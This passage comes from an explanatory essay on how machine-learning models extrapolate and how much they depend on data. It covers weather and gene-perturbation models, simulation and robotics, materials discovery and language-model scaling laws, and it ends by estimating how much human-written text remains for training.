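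More data can partly make up for this. In small tests on simple waves, Liu and colleagues found that the error in the model's map fell with the amount of data *D* and rose with the number of intervals *V*:

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × *D*^(−1.15) × *V*^(1.33)

By this formula, doubling the number of intervals requires about 2.2 times as much data for an equally good map. At larger scales, however, the gains from extra data shrank markedly, and reducing the number of intervals helped much more.

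Their solution was to give the model the coordinates as ordinary numbers, and to add noise during training so that small errors did not build up. The model then learned to fit ellipses, as Kepler had. To get something closer to Newton's theory, they restricted it to the most recent positions. Over a short time step Δ*t*, Newtonian motion follows

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δ*t*²

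A model given a long stretch of an orbit can continue the curve. One given only the last two positions has to work out the acceleration, which depends on the distance from the sun. Researchers found that such models did represent the force.

This shows that the same general type of network can learn a force law from orbits alone, given the right inductive bias. Smoothness and reliance on the recent past are assumptions that apply to much of physics. But the researchers knew which law they were looking for when they chose these assumptions, and they used idealised orbits around a fixed sun. Someone studying an unknown system would not know in advance which assumptions were right.

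### Cells with two genes changed

In biology, the equations are mostly unknown. Researchers can raise or lower the activity of a gene and measure how the activity of thousands of others changes, but there are far too many combinations to test. Several groups have therefore trained large models on data from millions of cells, hoping to predict the effects of untested combinations.

Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, compared seven such models with methods so simple that nobody would take them for realistic biology. One test used cells in which experimenters had activated 100 genes individually and 124 pairs of genes together. The models trained on all the single genes and half the pairs, then predicted the effects of the other pairs. The simplest serious competitor just added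 up the two individual effects:

predicted activity = activity with A + activity with B − activity in untreated cells

If a gene has an activity of 5 in untreated cells, 7 when A is active and 6 when B is active, adding the two changes to the untreated level predicts 5 + 2 + 1 = 8 when both are active. All seven models had substantially larger errors than this sum, which used no data on pairs.

Simple addition misses interactions, where two genes together have an effect you would not expect from their separate effects. Interactions are often what biologists most want to find, and the full data contained 5,035 of them. None of the seven models identified them better than a rule that always predicts no change from untreated cells. The models seldom predicted that two genes would reinforce each other, and were usually wrong when they did.

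Another test had models predict the effects of altering single genes that were not altered in the training data. No deep-learning model consistently did better than predicting the average effect of all the alterations in training. The best method was a simple linear model that used results from the same kind of experiment in a different type of cell. It worked best for genes that behaved similarly in both types. Training on millions of unaltered cells helped only a little by comparison, which makes sense if data from altered and unaltered cells provide different information, as the causal hierarchy theorem suggests.

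Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025), at Pfizer, also reported in *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness* that a simple baseline beat the leading deep-learning methods. *Systema* found that averages did about as well as three established methods across ten datasets. *A Neural-Network-Free Calibration Matches or Beats Deep Single-Cell Perturbation Response Models* extends the comparison to a different task, predicting how an untested group of cells responds to a known stimulus.

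The review *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, however, notes that large models do better on some other measures and concludes that "the jury is still out". The measure matters because cautious predictions have a low average error when most genes barely respond. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues also used only four datasets, all from laboratory cell lines, so better models or more varied experiments could change the result.

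### What makes extrapolation possible

In these experiments, systems predicted unfamiliar cases correctly when something connected those cases to the training data. The connection can be a symmetry, meaning a change that leaves the laws the same. The laws of motion, for example, look the same from a camera moving at a steady speed. Suppose a model has trained on balls with speeds from 1 to 4 and must predict the motion of one moving at 5. From a camera moving in the same direction at 2, the ball's speed is 3, which is within the training range. If a developer builds this symmetry into the model, predicting the faster ball requires only interpolation, not extrapolation.

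No symmetry turns a weak cyclone into a strong one, so a built-in symmetry won't let a model extrapolate from one to the other. Built-in equations can help a model extrapolate further, because they describe how the system behaves under conditions it has never been in. Vafa and colleagues cite work by Lemos and colleagues (2023), who recovered Newton's law of gravity from orbits using a network with his laws of motion built in. This works only where the equations hold, so a model limited to Newtonian physics would still get Mercury's orbit slightly wrong.

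Not every true equation is useful to a particular model. Near the centre of a storm, FourCastNet's winds and pressures violated a basic physical balance, but the violation was no worse in the models trained without strong storms. Sun and colleagues conclude that the missing examples were the main reason those models failed on strong storms, and that enforcing the balance might not fix the failure.

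Giving rare events more weight in the loss can help a model learn from the few examples it has, but does nothing for an event with no examples. Researchers can instead widen the training data's coverage by simulating the missing cases. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) slightly altered the starting conditions of Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in 2022, until a weather model showed it turning towards the United States with a central pressure more than 20 hectopascals below that of Hurricane Sandy in 2012. Such storms could serve as training data, provided the weather model is right about storms nobody has seen.

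Finally, a system can transfer what it learned under related conditions. The storms in other oceans and the experiments in other cell types helped because they involved similar mechanisms. The storms at higher latitudes did not help, although their pressures were just as low. An event with no local precedent may therefore be predictable if something similar has happened elsewhere. Sun and colleagues have since examined Dubai's unprecedented 2024 rainfall as a case of this kind, in a paper cited in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (2026).

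### Generalising into new dimensions

A stronger cyclone lies further along a scale on which the data already vary, but a system may also need to generalise in a direction in which the data do not vary at all. Ord calls this "hyperpolation". If all the data points lie on a line drawn across a map, predicting between them is interpolation, predicting further along the line is extrapolation, and predicting anywhere off the line is hyperpolation.

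This sounds impossible, but Ord gives examples in which the data do suggest an answer. Suppose measurements along a line follow the curve

*f*(*x*) = cos √(*x*² + 400)

The 400 looks arbitrary. But 400 is 20², and the square root of *x*² + *y*² is the distance from a central point. The curve is therefore what one would see by cutting through a circular ripple 20 units from its centre:

*f*(*x*, *y*) = cos √(*x*² + *y*²)

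The ripple has a simpler formula than the slice, and Ord takes this as a reason to believe in the ripple. The line also crosses the ripple at many distances from the centre, so the data contain evidence about the ripple's shape. But other surfaces fit the data equally well, including one that repeats the same curve at every value of *y*, and only a preference for simplicity favours the ripple. The data also don't determine which side of the line the centre is on.

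In this example, the solver knows that there is a second dimension and that it is a direction in space like the first. Scientists often know neither. Suppose someone measures the pressure and volume of a fixed amount of gas, always at 300 kelvin (27°C). For one mole of gas, pressure times volume always comes to about 2,494 joules. This value is 8.314 times the temperature, but the measurements don't show that it depends on temperature rather than on, say, the material of the container. A learner that knew enough about heat could suggest temperature and test the idea by repeating the measurements with a warmer gas.

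Some AI systems appear to hyperpolate very well. For example, a video model can generate the next few seconds from one photograph, although a single image contains no variation over time. Ord explains that the model has learned how scenes usually change by training on a huge number of videos, so time is a new dimension for the photograph but not for the training data.

Ord also describes how evolution produced eyes, wings and brains from single-celled ancestors that had nothing like them. Mutations change the letters of an organism's DNA, and a long series of these changes can specify a body unlike any that existed before. The environment tests each body, so evolution can work without predicting which ones will succeed.

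## How far can simulation replace real-world data?

Testing in the real environment, as evolution does, is slow. A simulator is a program that applies a set of rules to a starting situation and calculates what happens next. Engineers can use one to test thousands of simulated robots at once, faster than real time, and without damaging hardware when a robot falls.

A simulator computes the consequences of its rules. Some of these are discoveries, like new theorems, because nobody had worked them out before. But a simulator provides no evidence about effects its rules leave out. If its programmers don't know that a wet glass is more slippery than a dry one, their simulated robot will never drop a glass for that reason, however many times they run the program.

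Simulation can also help test a theory if researchers compare the results with observations. *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) discusses an example from cosmology. Researchers simulate the early universe from the equations of general relativity, vary quantities such as the density of matter, and check whether the galaxies that form look like real ones. Simulating the whole universe this way would take too much computing, but a neural network trained on detailed simulations of a small cube of space might simulate a much larger volume. The network would speed up the calculation, but the evidence for or against a theory of dark matter would still come from telescopes.

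### A simulator with nothing missing

AlphaZero's chess simulator was perfect because it used the actual rules of chess. For any position, its neural network estimates how promising each legal move is and who is likely to win. Before each move, the program uses the rules to explore several hundred continuations and the network to evaluate them. It plays both sides of a game, and training then adjusts the network's estimates to match the moves the search favored and the final result. A better network improves the search, which produces better games to learn from. Silver and colleagues reported in 2018 that AlphaZero had played 44 million games of chess against itself.

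AlphaZero found some chess ideas that were new to people. Schut and colleagues (2023) extracted strategic ideas from its network that were rare in human games and showed examples to four grandmasters, who all then did better on similar positions. These ideas followed from rules that players had known for centuries.

Even with a perfect simulator, a learner can miss important positions, because it sees only the games it plays. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an opponent to find weaknesses in KataGo, a superhuman Go program that learned much as AlphaZero did. The opponent won over 97% of its games by steering KataGo into positions that KataGo misjudged.

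### The simulation lemma

Outside games, a simulator's rules are usually approximations. The simulation lemma bounds how much a small error in those rules can distort an estimate of how well a policy, or way of choosing actions, will perform.

Suppose a robot receives a reward between 0 and 1 at every step, and each step's reward counts for 99% as much as the one before, so the discount, γ, is 0.99. The value of a policy is its expected total discounted reward, which is at most 1/(1 − γ), or 100. The transition error, ε, is the total absolute difference between the simulator's probabilities for what happens next and the true ones. If a simulated gripper drops a glass 1% of the time and the real one drops it 2% of the time, the probabilities of dropping and holding are each wrong by 0.01, so ε is 0.02.

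If the simulator gets the rewards right and ε is the largest error in any situation, the original lemma guarantees that

error in value ≤ γε / (2(1 − γ)²)

For an ε of 0.001, this is

0.99 × 0.001 / (2 × 0.01²) ≈ 5

out of a maximum of 100. For an ε of 0.02 it is 99, so the guarantee says almost nothing. As *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out, the bound grows with the square of the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), which is roughly the number of steps that matter. A longer task gives the simulator more chances to go wrong, and each mistake has more later steps to affect.

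The original lemma exaggerates the danger, because it counts new mistakes even in runs that have already gone completely wrong. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, corrected this and obtained

error in value ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − ε/2))

The guarantee limits the error in the machine's estimated value to 4.7 when ε is 0.001 and about 50 when ε is 0.02. No better guarantee is possible, because the error reaches this limit in at least one case. In that case, the real machine earns 1 at every step forever, while the simulated one has an ε/2 chance of breaking down permanently at each step. When ε is 0.02, that 1% risk reduces the machine's value from 100 to about 50. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that further improvement must come from training simulators differently, rather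 than from a better proof.

This bound describes the worst case, in which the simulator is as wrong as possible in every situation, always in the same direction, and one mistake eliminates all future reward. In practice, errors often cancel, and a robot that drops a plastic cup can usually pick it up again. However, choosing a policy for its high score in a simulator favours policies the simulator overrates. Lobel and Parr show that the best policy in the simulator can fall short of the best policy in the real world by up to twice the bound.

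The lemma also takes ε as known, and measuring it requires real data. To get from an ε of 0.02 to one of 0.001 in the gripper example, somebody must pin down the 2% chance of a drop to within 0.05 percentage points. For a standard error of that size, the number of real attempts needed is

0.02 × 0.98 / 0.0005² ≈ 78,000

and that covers only one kind of glass and one way of holding it.

### From simulated robots to real ones

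The sim-to-real gap is the loss of performance when something learned in simulation is used in the real world. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) traces it to many small differences. Most simulators treat robots and objects as perfectly rigid, although real ones bend and vibrate. They reduce contact, such as a finger touching a cup, to a few points and a simple friction formula. Simulated motors respond instantly, and simulated batteries seldom run down, whereas a real battery's voltage drops under load, when the robot needs the most force. Cameras, communication delays, wear and heat add further differences.

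Training can make the differences between simulation and reality matter more. A simulated robot trained by trial and error may learn to score well by exploiting a flaw in the simulator, for example by using a grip that could not hold in reality.

Engineers can make a simulator more accurate by measuring the robot's weight, friction and delays, or by training a network to predict the remaining difference between simulated and real movements and adding that prediction as a correction. Both methods use real data, but usually much less than learning the whole task from real trials would require.

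Another response, called domain randomisation, is to vary the simulator so much that the real world looks like one more variation. Suppose a robot must hold a 300-gram glass, which weighs about 2.9 newtons, between two fingers. Friction at both fingers has to support the glass, so each must press with a force of at least

2.9 / (2 × friction coefficient) newtons

If the simulator always uses a friction coefficient of 0.5, the robot can learn to press with just over 2.9 newtons, and will then drop a real glass whose coefficient is 0.3. If the coefficient varies from 0.2 to 0.8 during training, the robot must either press with over 7 newtons every time or learn to tighten its grip when the glass begins to slip. Either policy works without the robot knowing the true coefficient in advance. But pressing that hard would crush a paper cup, and both policies may fail if the real glass has a coefficient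 of 0.1.

Aljalbout and colleagues cite evidence that a model of the world leads to better control if it is accurate in the situations a good policy encounters than if it is equally accurate everywhere, so a simulator doesn't have to be accurate in every respect. They also credit simulation with robots that walk over rough ground and drones that have beaten human champions in races.

### The argument about robot data

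In *Closing the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics*, Goldberg (2025) argues that simulation works well for flying and walking but is unreliable for handling objects, where an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water.

He estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read or view the text and images used to train a large vision-language model. The largest reported set of robot data covered about one year. At the current rate, he writes, collecting an equivalent amount of robot data would take 100,000 years. Internet video does not close this gap, because computer vision cannot yet recover precise three-dimensional movements from it.

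The figure gives a sense of scale but is not a forecast, because it depends on robots needing as much data as language models and on collection not speeding up. If 10,000 robots worked around the clock, they would produce 100,000 years of data in ten years. Goldberg proposes using conventional engineering to make robots reliable enough for paid work, then learning from the data they record. His example is Ambi Robotics, a company he co-founded, whose package-sorting machines gathered 22 years of data in four years, though that data has narrow coverage.

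Sergey Levine, a roboticist and co-founder of the company Physical Intelligence, makes a more general case for real data. In a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he said that a system can use experience it generates itself to rehearse and consider alternatives, but not to learn more about the world. This is the data-processing inequality applied to robots. Levine still sees a use for simulation. A trainee pilot learns from a flight simulator because she knows she will have to fly a real plane, whereas a model trained on simulated and real data learns them as two separate tasks. He expects models to make better use of simulation once they have learned a lot from real data, as he says language models already do with synthetic text.

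In *Sporks of AGI* (2025), Levine also argued that surrogate data, such as simulations or videos of people, become less useful as models improve. Such data help only with behaviour that works both in the surrogate and on the real robot, and only if the model treats the two as the same situation. A stronger model is better at telling them apart, so it may learn a separate behaviour for each. Hiding the differences from the model withholds information it could have used. One reader replied that tennis players develop most of their skill through drills before they face strong opponents, so the important question is how much real data a robot needs.

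### What the robot experiments found

Several groups have measured how much simulated demonstrations help a real robot. *Sim-and-Real Co-Training* (2025) tested an arm and a humanoid on tasks such as pouring and closing a door. *Variable-Friction In-Hand Manipulation for Arbitrary Objects via Diffusion-Based Imitation Learning* (2025) tested a robot hand on moving an object within its grip, a task that depends heavily on friction. The robot in *V-CAGE* (2026) put four blocks on a plate, and the robot in *InstructMove* (2026) picked up five types of objects. *Getting Out and Getting Back* (2026) added about 1,500 simulated demonstrations to 100 real ones.

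| Study | Real data only | Simulated data only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Sim-and-Real Co-Training* | 45.3% | – | 83.2% |
| *Variable-Friction In-Hand Manipulation* | 54.0% | 32.0% | 71.3% |
| *V-CAGE* | 20% | – | 55% |
| *InstructMove*, lifting | 22% | 22% | 36% |
| *Getting Out and Getting Back* | 52% | – | 86% |

Adding simulated data helped in every row, but the combined datasets were also larger, so these results don't show that a simulated demonstration is as good as a real one. *InstructMove* compared equal numbers of each. With 200 demonstrations of either kind, the robot lifted the object in 11 of 50 trials, but it reached the object more often after simulated training (26 trials against 19). The simulated demonstrations included a wider range of objects, which may have made up for their lower realism.

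Simulation also seems to help most where real data are sparse. In *Getting Out and Getting Back*, the largest gains came in conditions the real demonstrations did not cover. Matching the simulated world more closely to the real one raised success by 18 percentage points on average. For one object in the robot-hand study, performance stopped improving after 200 real demonstrations, at 73.3% without simulated data and 93.3% with it.

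*Zero-HLM* (2026), a study of a humanoid that moves around while handling objects, found that training on a mix of real and simulated demonstrations can be worse than training on simulated ones alone. On one task, the robot succeeded in 45% of trials after training on 100 real and 400 simulated demonstrations, and in 55% after training on 100 real and 800 simulated ones. It did better with the 800 simulated demonstrations alone. The researchers suggest that remaining differences in appearance between real and simulated images may have limited the benefit of mixing, which is roughly what one would expect from Levine's argument. With only 20 trials per task, however, the differences in success rate could be partly due to chance.

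The strongest evidence against the need for real robot data comes from *MolmoB0T* (2026), which trained a robot model, MolmoBot, on 1.7 million simulated demonstrations. These were generated in a collection of over 200,000 indoor scenes, with randomised lighting, textures, friction and camera positions. MolmoBot then succeeded in 79.2% of 120 trials of picking up and placing objects in four real settings that were new to it. π0.5, a model from Levine's company whose training included more than 10,000 hours of real robot data, succeeded in 39.2%.

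The two models differ in design as well as data. To separate these effects, the developers trained a copy of an older Physical Intelligence model, π0, entirely on their simulated demonstrations. The copy did significantly better than the original, which had learned from real demonstrations. Simulated data can therefore be better than real data for a task like this one, if the simulated data are plentiful and varied enough.

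The result is narrow because MolmoBot's simulated training concentrated on the kind of task in the test, and picking things up and putting them down requires less delicate control of contact than moving them within the hand. A version trained to open doors grasped the handle in 4 of 9 trials and opened the door in 2, although hardware faults contributed to the failures. MolmoBot had also learned from real data of another kind, because its developers built it on a vision-language model already trained on a large collection of images and text. They kept the image-processing part fixed, partly to keep it from adapting to the simulator's artificial appearance. Levine could still be right that real data make simulation usable, even if those data need not come from robots.

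### Simulators that learn their own rules

A developer can also train a network to act as the simulator. LeCun and Manyika describe such a network, called a world model, which predicts the next state of the world from the current state and an imagined action. A robot can use it to compare many possible actions before taking one.

Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) tested this with *V-JEPA 2*, which follows LeCun's proposal to predict an abstract description of a scene rather than every pixel. The model was trained on over a million hours of internet video and then on less than 62 hours of robot arm recordings. To plan a movement, it predicts the outcomes of many action sequences and chooses the one whose predicted outcome is closest to a picture of the goal. The arm takes the first step, and the model plans again from the new camera image. In two laboratories that had supplied none of the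 training data, the arm picked up and placed objects in 65 to 80% of trials when the model was also given pictures of the intermediate steps.

A learned world model can include effects that no programmer knows how to write down, such as the way a towel crumples. Levine thinks a good model probably contains more information about such details than a person has, but points out that this information came from recordings of the world. The model will have gaps wherever the recordings do, and the video models that turned blue balls into squares show how badly a network can simulate unfamiliar cases.

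Developers sometimes also train such models on simulated data. *Efficient Sim-to-Real Transfer of World-Action Models from Synthetic Priors* (2026) trained one on about 800 simulated demonstrations per task and no real ones. The robot succeeded in 35% of real trials on average, which is well short of reliable but better than a different type of model trained on 10 or 50 real demonstrations.

### Materials: known laws, approximate calculations

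In materials science, quantum mechanics describes the electrons in ordinary matter extremely well, but the computation needed to solve its equations exactly grows exponentially with the number of electrons. Most researchers instead use density functional theory (DFT), which works with the overall density of electrons rather than tracking each one. DFT would be exact if anyone knew the right formula for one component of the energy, but researchers have to approximate it. A common choice for solids is the PBE approximation, which dates from 1996.

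PBE is good enough for many purposes but has systematic errors. It puts silicon's band gap, the energy needed to free an electron to carry current, at about 0.6 electronvolts, while the measured value is about 1.1. Used alone, it also misses most of the weak attraction that holds the layers of graphite together.

A model trained on PBE calculations will reproduce these errors because it is trained to match them. The choice of simulated structures can add further errors. Deng and colleagues found in 2024 that three widely used models of the forces between atoms underestimated how strongly materials resist distortion, because most of their training examples showed atoms close to their resting positions. A small amount of further training, sometimes on a single extra calculation, largely corrected the problem. More simulation can fill gaps in the training data like this one, but more PBE calculations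 would not correct the band gap.

The best-known attempt to discover materials by simulation is GNoME, which Merchant, Batzner and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in 2023. A neural network proposed crystals that might be stable, DFT calculations checked them, and the network learned from the results before proposing more. The process yielded 2.2 million candidates, of which about 381,000 were stable against all known competing materials, including the other candidates. The network's energy predictions had an average error of about 11 thousandths of an electronvolt (11 meV) per atom, measured against DFT rather than experiment.

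Other researchers had independently made 736 of the predicted crystals, which shows that the predictions were often sound. But in 2024 the chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri argued that there was little evidence that the list included compounds that were simultaneously new, credible and useful.

Also in 2023, Szymanski and colleagues reported that the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, had made 41 of 58 target compounds chosen from DFT predictions in 17 days. Leeman and colleagues (2024) re-examined the X-ray data and concluded that the laboratory had discovered no new materials. They thought about two-thirds of the claimed successes were probably disordered versions of known compounds. In the predictions, each element had its own positions in the crystal, but in the real samples different elements probably shared positions at random.

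This is an error that a simulator can easily make. The standard calculation finds the energy of an ordered crystal at absolute zero, while the A-Lab heated its ingredients in furnaces. Heat favours disorder. If two elements in equal amounts share a set of positions at random, at temperature *T* the disorder lowers the free energy, which determines stability, by

*kT* ln 2 per shared position

where *k* is Boltzmann's constant. At 1,000°C this is about 76 meV. If a fifth of the atoms occupy such positions, it comes to about 15 meV per atom, which is more than GNoME's average error. Physicists understand this effect well, but including it for every candidate takes far more computing, because there are so many ways to arrange the atoms.

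Researchers have since made the calculations more accurate. Kaplan and colleagues (2025) released *MatPES*, a set of about 400,000 carefully chosen structures, including a version that uses a better approximation than PBE. Models trained on it matched or beat others trained on much larger datasets. Microsoft's *Skala* (2025) learned the missing part of DFT's formula from near-exact calculations on small molecules, which take a great deal of computing time. Its error for the energy needed to split such a molecule into atoms is about 1 kilocalorie per mole, which chemists regard as comparable to a good experiment. It takes little more computing time than simple approximations.

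As in robotics, a small amount of experimental data can make a large amount of simulated data more useful by correcting the remaining errors. Jha, Gupta and colleagues (2022) trained a model on a large collection of DFT results and then on a much smaller set of measurements. They tested it on 137 materials kept out of training, predicting the energy released or absorbed when each compound forms. The model's average error was 64 meV per atom, compared with at least 76 for DFT itself.

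*Skala*'s improvement, by contrast, came mainly from computing. Its developers could calculate better training data because the underlying laws were already known, whereas a roboticist can't calculate the friction of an unfamiliar glass this way. More accurate energies still leave a chemist to work out which ingredients to mix and how long to heat them, and a crystal that calculations predict is stable may be impossible to make.

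## Is language-model training short of data or of computing power?

Developers who want more human-written text have to find it, because they can't calculate it the way chemists can calculate extra training data for a model of molecules. Computing power is easier to expand, and AI developers have been using several times more of it each year. Whether language models are now short of text depends on how much text is left, and on how much a shortage of text or of computing power adds to their loss.

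### The Chinchilla formula

In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text. They then fitted a formula to the final losses:

L(*N*, *D*) = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

*N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. The loss *L* is the average of ln(1/*p*), where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. For example, a model that always had to guess among about seven equally likely tokens would have a loss of 1.97.

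*E* is the loss that would remain even for an ideal predictor, which would often fail to predict what comes next because most sentences could continue in several ways. The second term is the loss from the model's limited size, and the third is the loss from limited data. Researchers call the formula the Chinchilla scaling law, after a model with 70 billion parameters that Hoffmann's group trained on 1.4 trillion tokens to test their conclusions.

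The published constants turned out to be wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, read the sizes and losses of about 240 of the models off a coloured chart in the original paper and fitted the formula again:

L(*N*, *D*) = 1.8172 + 482.01/*N*^0.3478 + 2085.43/*D*^0.3658

They had noticed that margins of error as narrow as the original ones would have required about 600,000 training runs. One of the original researchers later confirmed that the team's fitting program had stopped too early.

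For Chinchilla itself, the corrected formula gives

1.8172 + 0.0815 + 0.0752 = 1.9739

With the original constants, the data term is 0.142, almost twice as high, which overstates how much Chinchilla lost by having limited data.

Training takes roughly 6*ND* arithmetic operations, so a developer with a fixed computing budget can have a larger model only by using less text. The best split is the one at which a 1% change in model size matters as much as a 1% change in data:

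α*A*/*N*^α = β*B*/*D*^β

The two exponents are almost the same, so the two terms should be about equal, as they are for Chinchilla. The developer should therefore increase model size and data at about the same rate, keeping roughly 20 tokens per parameter. The faulty constants implied about 70 tokens per parameter.

DeepMind's earlier model Gopher split its computing power poorly between model size and training data. It had 280 billion parameters but only 300 billion training tokens. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, estimates that training Gopher took slightly more computing than training Chinchilla, yet the corrected formula gives Gopher a higher loss of about 2.00, with 0.132 from limited data and only 0.050 from limited size. Gopher was data-limited because its developers used too little text, although more was available.

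*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) re-examined the original method and confirmed its advice on how to divide a computing budget between model size and data. The Chinchilla formula, which adds separate loss terms for limited model size and limited data, is less reliable for predicting the loss of much larger models. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a law that mostly predicts better. On one set of training runs, its error for larger models was about a third of the Chinchilla formula's, though the two did about equally well on the furthest extrapolations.

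### An infinitely large model on fixed data

Suppose a developer has only Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens but unlimited computing power, and uses it to make the model larger. With ten times the parameters, the corrected formula gives a loss of 1.929, and with a hundred times, 1.909. As *N* grows without limit, the second term disappears and the loss approaches

1.8172 + 0.0752 = 1.8924

The remaining 0.0752 is the loss due to missing data, and no increase in the size of the model can remove it.

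A finite model trained on more text can do as well as an infinitely large one trained on Chinchilla's text. Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 16 trillion tokens. If its text had been like Chinchilla's, the formula would also give it a loss of 1.892. By Epoch AI's estimates, training it took about 65 times as much computing as training Chinchilla.

The same calculation for larger collections of text shows how slowly the data term shrinks:

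| Training tokens | Loss from missing data | Loss of an infinitely large model |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 trillion (Chinchilla) | 0.075 | 1.892 |
| 15 trillion (Llama 3) | 0.032 | 1.849 |
| 300 trillion | 0.011 | 1.828 |

The last two rows are far outside the range of the original experiments, which used at most 500 billion tokens. Besiroglu and colleagues also report a standard error of 0.03 for the floor, about as large as the data term for Llama 3. The table is therefore more reliable for the pattern than for the exact losses.

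Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, tested the pattern directly on a small scale. They restricted training to 200 million tokens and increased the model from 150 million to 1.4 billion parameters. With the usual settings, the largest model did worse than one less than half its size, because it had overfitted, learning peculiarities of its training text that did not apply to other text. The researchers then strengthened a setting called weight decay, which keeps parameters small and so discourages overfitting. The loss now fell steadily with size and fitted

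loss = 3.43 + 0.05/*N*^1.02

with *N* in billions. By this formula the 1.4-billion-parameter model was already within about 0.04 of the limit. The limit applies to that training method, and the researchers reached a lower one by combining several models.

### Compute-bound, data-bound or model-bound?

A developer who has run out of fresh text can keep training on the old text by repeating or paraphrasing it. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* adds this option to the Chinchilla formula:

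loss = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/(*D* + η*D*′)^β

Here *D* is the number of fresh tokens, *D*′ is the number of repeated or paraphrased ones, and η (eta) is the value of one of these extra tokens relative to a fresh one. η falls as the extra tokens accumulate, so their total value levels off. A run is compute-bound while more training on the same text would still lower the loss. It is data-bound once that stops helping but fresh text still would, and model-bound once neither helps.

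The researchers fitted the formula to models of 14 million to 600 million parameters. Their constants give approximately these losses for two models with 20 fresh tokens per parameter:

| Training | 30 million parameters | 600 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| One pass through the text | 5.4 | 2.7 |
| Unlimited repetition of the same text | 3.7 | 2.4 |
| Unlimited fresh text | 2.9 | 2.0 |

The smaller model is compute-bound from 5.4 down to 3.7, then data-bound down to 2.9, where it becomes model-bound. For the larger model, the compute-bound range is much narrower, from 2.7 to 2.4. The formula implies that this range continues to narrow as models grow, which would leave the largest models with little to gain from rereading. But this extrapolates to models hundreds of times larger than any the researchers trained.

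An experimenter can find out what limits a training run by changing one thing at a time and measuring the loss on held-out text. If training the same model longer on the same text lowers the loss, the run was short of computing power. If it doesn't, but adding fresh text does, the run was short of data. If neither lowers the loss, a larger model should help.

The test can mislead if the settings are poor, so they need adjusting at every step. Kim and colleagues found that repeating the text too many times raised the loss under the usual weight decay, which an experimenter could mistake for a shortage of text when the cause was a bad setting.

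Testing a very large model this way would be expensive, so a developer might fit the formula to small models instead. When the researchers fitted it to models of 14 million and 30 million parameters, its predictions for models up to 20 times larger were typically off by about 8%. For the 600-million-parameter model in the table, that is an error of about 0.2. The compute-bound range is only 0.3 wide, so the prediction would be a rough guide at best.

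"Compute-bound" also has a narrower meaning than "compute-limited". A compute-bound run can still improve with more passes through its text, but it might improve more with fresh text if the developer had any. The smaller model could reduce its loss by 1.7 through repetition alone, but it would need less training to do so with fresh tokens.

### How much text is there?

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues made the best-known estimate of the supply of public human text in *Will we run out of data?* (2022). They expected developers to use up the high-quality part, about 10 trillion tokens, by 2024. In their 2024 revision, they predicted a later date, mainly because other researchers had found that carefully filtered web pages can be better training data than books and papers, and that models can be trained on the same text several times without much harm.

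The revised estimate starts from Google's index, which they put at about 250 billion pages. An average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes about four bytes:

250 billion × 7,000 / 4 ≈ 440 trillion tokens

After allowing for uncertainty in each number, they give a median of 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% range from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. They estimate that developers can use only 10 to 40% of this after removing duplicates and poor text, but that training on the remainder repeatedly is equivalent to having two to five times as much of it. This gives an effective stock of about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

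Villalobos and colleagues gave an 80% chance that a single training run would use the whole stock between 2026 and 2032, with a median of 2028. The date also depends on how developers divide their budgets. Many train a smaller model on more text than the Chinchilla rule recommends, because a smaller model costs less to run afterwards. If they used five times the recommended number of tokens per parameter, the date would shift from 2028 to 2027.

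Private messages and closed social-media platforms contain much more text, but Villalobos and colleagues calculated that using all of it would delay the shortage by only about a year and a half. Using it would also violate the privacy of the people who wrote it. Paying people to write would be slow and expensive. Ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce about 70 trillion words a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars.

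### How fast are supply and demand growing?

Kim and colleagues put the growth of web data at 3% a year and the growth of computing power used for pre-training, the main stage of training on text, at fourfold a year. The web figure is uncertain, because Villalobos and colleagues found conflicting evidence about the size of the web and settled on a range of 0 to 10% a year. The computing figure may now be slightly low, since Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that the computing power used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020.

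Under the Chinchilla rule, if computing grows fivefold a year, developers should increase model size and training data by the same factor, the square root of five, or about 2.2 times a year. Actual data growth has been similar or faster. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that training datasets grew 2.4 times a year between 2010 and 2024, while Epoch AI's tracker gives 3.7 times a year for language datasets.

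Llama 3 was trained in 2024 on 15 trillion tokens, a twentieth of the estimated stock of text. If datasets kept growing 2.4-fold a year, they would reach the size of that stock in about three and a half years, in late 2027. If new text added 3% a year to the stock, this would be delayed by less than two months.

The computing power used for training may not keep growing so quickly. Epoch AI found that frontier training runs have become about 1.4 times longer each year. It expects them to reach about nine months around 2027, and runs longer than that make little economic sense. If everything else stayed the same, growth in computing power would then slow from 5 times a year to about 3.6, which would postpone a shortage of text but not prevent it.

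### What is known about frontier models?

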